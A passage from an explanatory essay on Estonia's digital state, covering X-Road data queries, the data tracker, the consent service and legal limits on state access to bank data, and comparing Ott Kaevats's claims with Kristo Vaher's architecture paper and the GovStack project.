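- A right to see who looked gives her a record of each access afterwards.
- A right to consent to sharing lets her decide whether the state passes her data to somebody else, such as a bank.
- A right to refuse the state would let her stop public authorities from using her data for their own work.

Estonians have no property right of this kind in state records, and even proposals to give them more control did not include one. Vaher (2020), in *Next Generation Digital Government Architecture*, discussed personal data vaults but warned that the government must prevent people from deleting their diplomas by mistake. Tax records pose a greater difficulty, since an owner with full control could erase the record of what she owed.

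### One X-Road query

Mari's city might offer residents a cheaper parking permit, in which case it needs to check where she lives. Under Estonia's "once-only" principle, it may not ask her for data that a national public body already holds, so it gets her address from the population register. The request travels over the X-Road, which Estonia launched in 2001:

1. The city's computer sends Mari's personal code to the city's security server, a gateway that every organisation on the X-Road must have.
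2. That server sends the request, encrypted, directly to the population register's security server. It doesn't pass through a central database.
3. The register's server checks the request, logs it and returns the address.

The personal code makes it easy to link records in different databases. Solvak and Lauringson point out in *A case study of the public sector digital ecosystem in Estonia* that this also increases the risk of misuse. In early 2024, about 190 public and 790 private organisations were using the X-Road, which handled roughly 255 million queries a month.

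Nobody asks Mari for permission during this exchange. Whitehouse reported that agencies request the citizen's permission only "if necessary", and the city makes a routine address check under its legal powers.

### Seeing who looked

Mari's right to see who looked at her data depends on the log in the third step. The data tracker, a service on the state portal eesti.ee, lets people see who viewed their data, when and for what purpose. It covers only databases that have joined, although Solvak and Lauringson write that it gives citizens the record of all requests about them. According to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, each database owner has to build the necessary X-Road service itself.

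Joining the tracker has been voluntary, and *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks* (Tähismaa, 2026) reports that only 22 of more than 300 state databases had joined by November 2026. If an official looks Mari up in one of the others, the tracker doesn't show her the lookup. She can still ask the agency directly, because data protection law entitles her to an overview.

Kaevats told Say that Estonians had "the potential to see who has been looking at data when and why". But the officials who drafted a bill to make the tracker compulsory wrote in July that people lacked an easy overview of who had used their data and why, and that this reduced trust in the state (Sepp, Aas, Jakobson and colleagues, 2026, *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*). Their draft allows exceptions, but an authority must justify relying on one.

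On 26 November the government approved amendments that would extend the tracker to about 300 databases, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service, if parliament agrees. Liisa Pakosta, the minister of justice and digital affairs, said people under surveillance would learn of it only after the proceedings had ended, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026).

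The tracker is also meant to deter snooping. Maarja Kirss of the Data Protection Inspectorate gives the example of a doctor who looks up a neighbour's medical records out of curiosity. The usual fine is no more than €100, but Kirss argues that officials behave better when they know the system logs every access, as Plantera reports in *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*. Kaevats admitted that "not many people check it as they trust the system", which weakens the deterrent. But a curious doctor can't know which neighbour will check. Pakosta said the tracker had helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack.

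In October 2026 Pakosta's ministry suspended the access of the police and the Internal Security Service to the enforcement register, through which agencies request bank data, because both had missed a deadline to connect their systems to the tracker (Daily Baltic, *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register*, 2026). This was a much heavier sanction than a €100 fine. The tax authority and bailiffs had met the deadline and kept their access.

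None of this covers data that private companies hold. When hackers stole the personal data of about 750,000 people through a flaw in pharmacy software, the tracker could not have warned the victims.

### Consenting to share

The consent service is the closest thing Estonia has to Kaevats's tokens. If Mari applies for a loan, the bank can ask to see her tax data and send her to eesti.ee, where she agrees or refuses before returning to the bank's website. If she agrees, the tax authority's database checks that her consent exists and sends the data over the X-Road. She can later see how the bank used her consent and withdraw it, which stops further transfers but doesn't take back the data the bank has already received.

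The Information System Authority's *Data consent service* stresses that consent is always voluntary. Mari may still feel some pressure to consent, since she might otherwise have to collect the documents herself and wait longer for her loan.

Kaevats's timetable was far too short. He had expected a pilot with health records within the year and wider use the year after. Developers started work on the consent service in July 2020, the first database joined at the end of 2021, and just over 20 companies were using it in 2024. The service began with financial data, and in *The consent service allows companies to ask the state for your data*, the agency described health and education data as part of a "bigger goal". The regulation that gives the service its legal basis came only in March 2026. Ott Velsberg, the government's outgoing chief data officer, had started work on it at the end of 2018,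 according to Plantera's *What it takes to get AI working in government*.

The service is also narrower than what Kaevats described. It governs the data the state passes to companies, while his token was supposed to accompany "every piece of data".

### Refusing the state

Estonians have no general right to refuse when the state wants to use their data, but the state needs a proper legal basis to do so. In July 2025 the Chancellor of Justice, who reviews whether laws and official practice are constitutional, found that authorities had obtained bank account data without one. They had sent banks tens of thousands of queries since the enforcement register opened the year before, ERR News reported in *Justice chancellor*.

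Pakosta suspended the Financial Intelligence Unit's access that summer, after an inspection found that it had obtained bank statements without an adequate legal basis or the account holders' consent. In October 2026 parliament approved safeguards and rules on when the unit may request such data again, according to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026). The rules set clearer legal limits on the state but do not let account holders veto requests for their data.

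Kaevats told Say, "It's not the government's data." That reasonably describes Mari's choice when a bank asks for her tax records, but not an investigation in which the law lets an agency look at her data without asking her.

### What Kaevats told other countries

Kaevats presented the Estonian design as a model for the world. He told Say that the country's experiments were meant to show that people can control their data, and that this kind of governance "would work in any domain". At the 2021 panel that IMD reported on, he called both the American and Chinese models of digitalisation "big brother-like" and wanted "a third option". He thought the EU was slowly getting closer to one with its data protection regulation.

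His view that mindset matters more than technology also shaped his advice to other countries. He told Whitehouse that many of them could make rapid progress if their civil services changed, though he acknowledged that France's system of government presented different challenges. He also called the central question an engineering question, not a political one, which is hard to reconcile with his emphasis on culture, because getting officials to give up control over their own systems is a political task.

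Kaevats is not known to have repeated or revised this advice since leaving office. Other Estonian officials have reached similar conclusions. Vladimir Svet, then infrastructure minister, said in Ukrinform's *Digital state impossible without trust in strong institutions* that building trust in legal institutions was harder than developing software. Velsberg told Plantera that other governments should copy Estonia's process more than its tools. He advised them to find one willing agency, test with it and then expand, and to give agencies practical help along with requirements. He recalled that most agencies had opposed the data tracker when he started.

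### The architecture paper

Kaevats contributed ideas to a much more critical account of Estonia's system, an architecture paper that Kristo Vaher, the government's chief technology officer, published in February 2020 as a set of proposals for debate. Vaher credited Kaevats with the Bürokratt idea and said many of the paper's concepts came from brainstorming with him.

The paper opens with an Estonian couple visiting Helsinki when labour starts early. They tell a phone, and a virtual assistant books a car, alerts the hospital and asks for consent to send medical data to Finland. Afterwards it arranges their benefits at home. Vaher thought the existing systems depended too closely on one another to support this. In an X-Road query, one system sends a request to another and waits for the response, so a failure in one can spread. He proposed smaller programs that post messages in shared "rooms".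 A hospital could announce a birth once, and each service that needed to act would pick up the message.

Vaher's paper undercuts some of the claims in the Whitehouse interview. Kaevats argued there that an attacker would have to break into 300 servers within a split second to compromise the system. Vaher wrote that it was difficult, if not impossible, to rule out cascading failures. Both could be right, because a system that is hard to break into can still fail when one part stops working. Whitehouse also described Estonia's "data embassy" in Luxembourg, a protected store of copies, as a way to keep systems running under almost any circumstances. According to Vaher, the services there were only backups and could not function independently.

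Vaher also wrote that ministries were "still prioritizing new solutions and new systems over maintenance", and that Estonia had neither the people nor the money to rebuild its technology every five years. The National Audit Office had given parliament a similar warning. Siim Sikkut, then the government's chief information officer, was the paper's main backer and commented on early drafts, so he probably shared Vaher's concern.

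Some of the neglect has continued. Sepp and colleagues reported in 2026 that agencies often submitted their database documentation late or not at all, and often failed to register changes in what the databases held. A state will struggle to show citizens how it uses data if it lacks a complete list of the data it keeps.

### Is Estonia too unusual to copy?

Estonia had several advantages that other countries can't easily reproduce. It is small, and it introduced a compulsory identity card with digital functions in 2002, so any service could count on users being able to log in. Vaher also cited heavy investment in education, the freedom to write new laws after independence in 1991, and the lack of old computer systems to replace. He thought much of that freedom had since gone, partly because of EU rules and partly because Estonia now had old systems of its own.

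Sikkut rejects the idea that Estonia is too small to be a useful example. He says in GovInsider's *Estonia's former CIO shares lessons on sustaining innovation* that being small was a handicap at first, because the country had few people to do the work and global technology companies had little interest in it. But Kaevats told Say that trust is higher in a small society because "everybody knows everybody". If he was right, people in a large country could be reluctant to use the same software.

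In 2017 researchers discovered a flaw in the cryptography of Estonia's universal identity card, and the country had to renew 494,000 of its 1.4 million active cards. Solvak and Lauringson found that the flaw had no noticeable effect on the use of digital services, which they attribute to the government's openness about the problem.

### Adopting one component at a time

A country may not need all of Estonia's advantages if it can adopt parts of the system separately. GovStack is based on that idea. The German development ministry, the Estonian foreign ministry, ITU and a foundation called the Digital Impact Alliance founded it in 2020, according to ESTDEV's *GovStack*. ESTDEV, Estonia's development agency, represents the foreign ministry in the project.

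A building block in GovStack is a reusable component that does one common job, such as checking a user's identity or moving data between agencies. Governments combine the blocks they need. GovStack publishes specifications, so a ministry can replace one supplier's component with another that meets the same specification. It also offers a test environment, training and a marketplace.

The e-Governance Conference biography calls Kaevats a co-founder, but ESTDEV's list of founders contains only organisations. He probably helped set up the project as an Estonian official, but his individual contribution is undocumented.

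In 2025, the Estonian company ADM Interactive was working with local groups in Kenya to develop three public services on GovStack principles, with ESTDEV funding. ESTDEV says the approach has reduced duplication and improved the user experience, but it gives no figures and has an interest in the project's success.

Ukraine has worked with GovStack since 2022. They first aligned Diia.Engine, a Ukrainian platform for building public services, with GovStack's standards and listed it on the marketplace. They are now creating a digital wallet, based on Ukraine's Diia app, that other countries can reuse, as GIZ explains in *Ukrainian models serve as a blueprint for other countries*. Ukraine is much larger than Estonia and shows that size need not prevent a digital state. It is weaker evidence for GovStack's method, because Ukraine already had its own platform when the partnership began.

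The best evidence that Estonia's data exchange layer, the X-Road, works elsewhere is that Finland and Iceland use it and now develop it jointly with Estonia. GovInsider's *Estonia’s X-Road* reports that Finland and Estonia connected their systems in 2018, which helps with taxes and services for the more than 100,000 Estonians who commute to Finland. But Finland and Iceland are small, wealthy states, so their success is a limited guide to how the X-Road would work in a country with weak public records or little trust in officials.

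States that adopt components separately can also leave out the ones that protect citizens. The X-Road moves data between agencies whether or not people can see the queries. Estonia ran it for 16 years before the data tracker appeared on eesti.ee in 2017.
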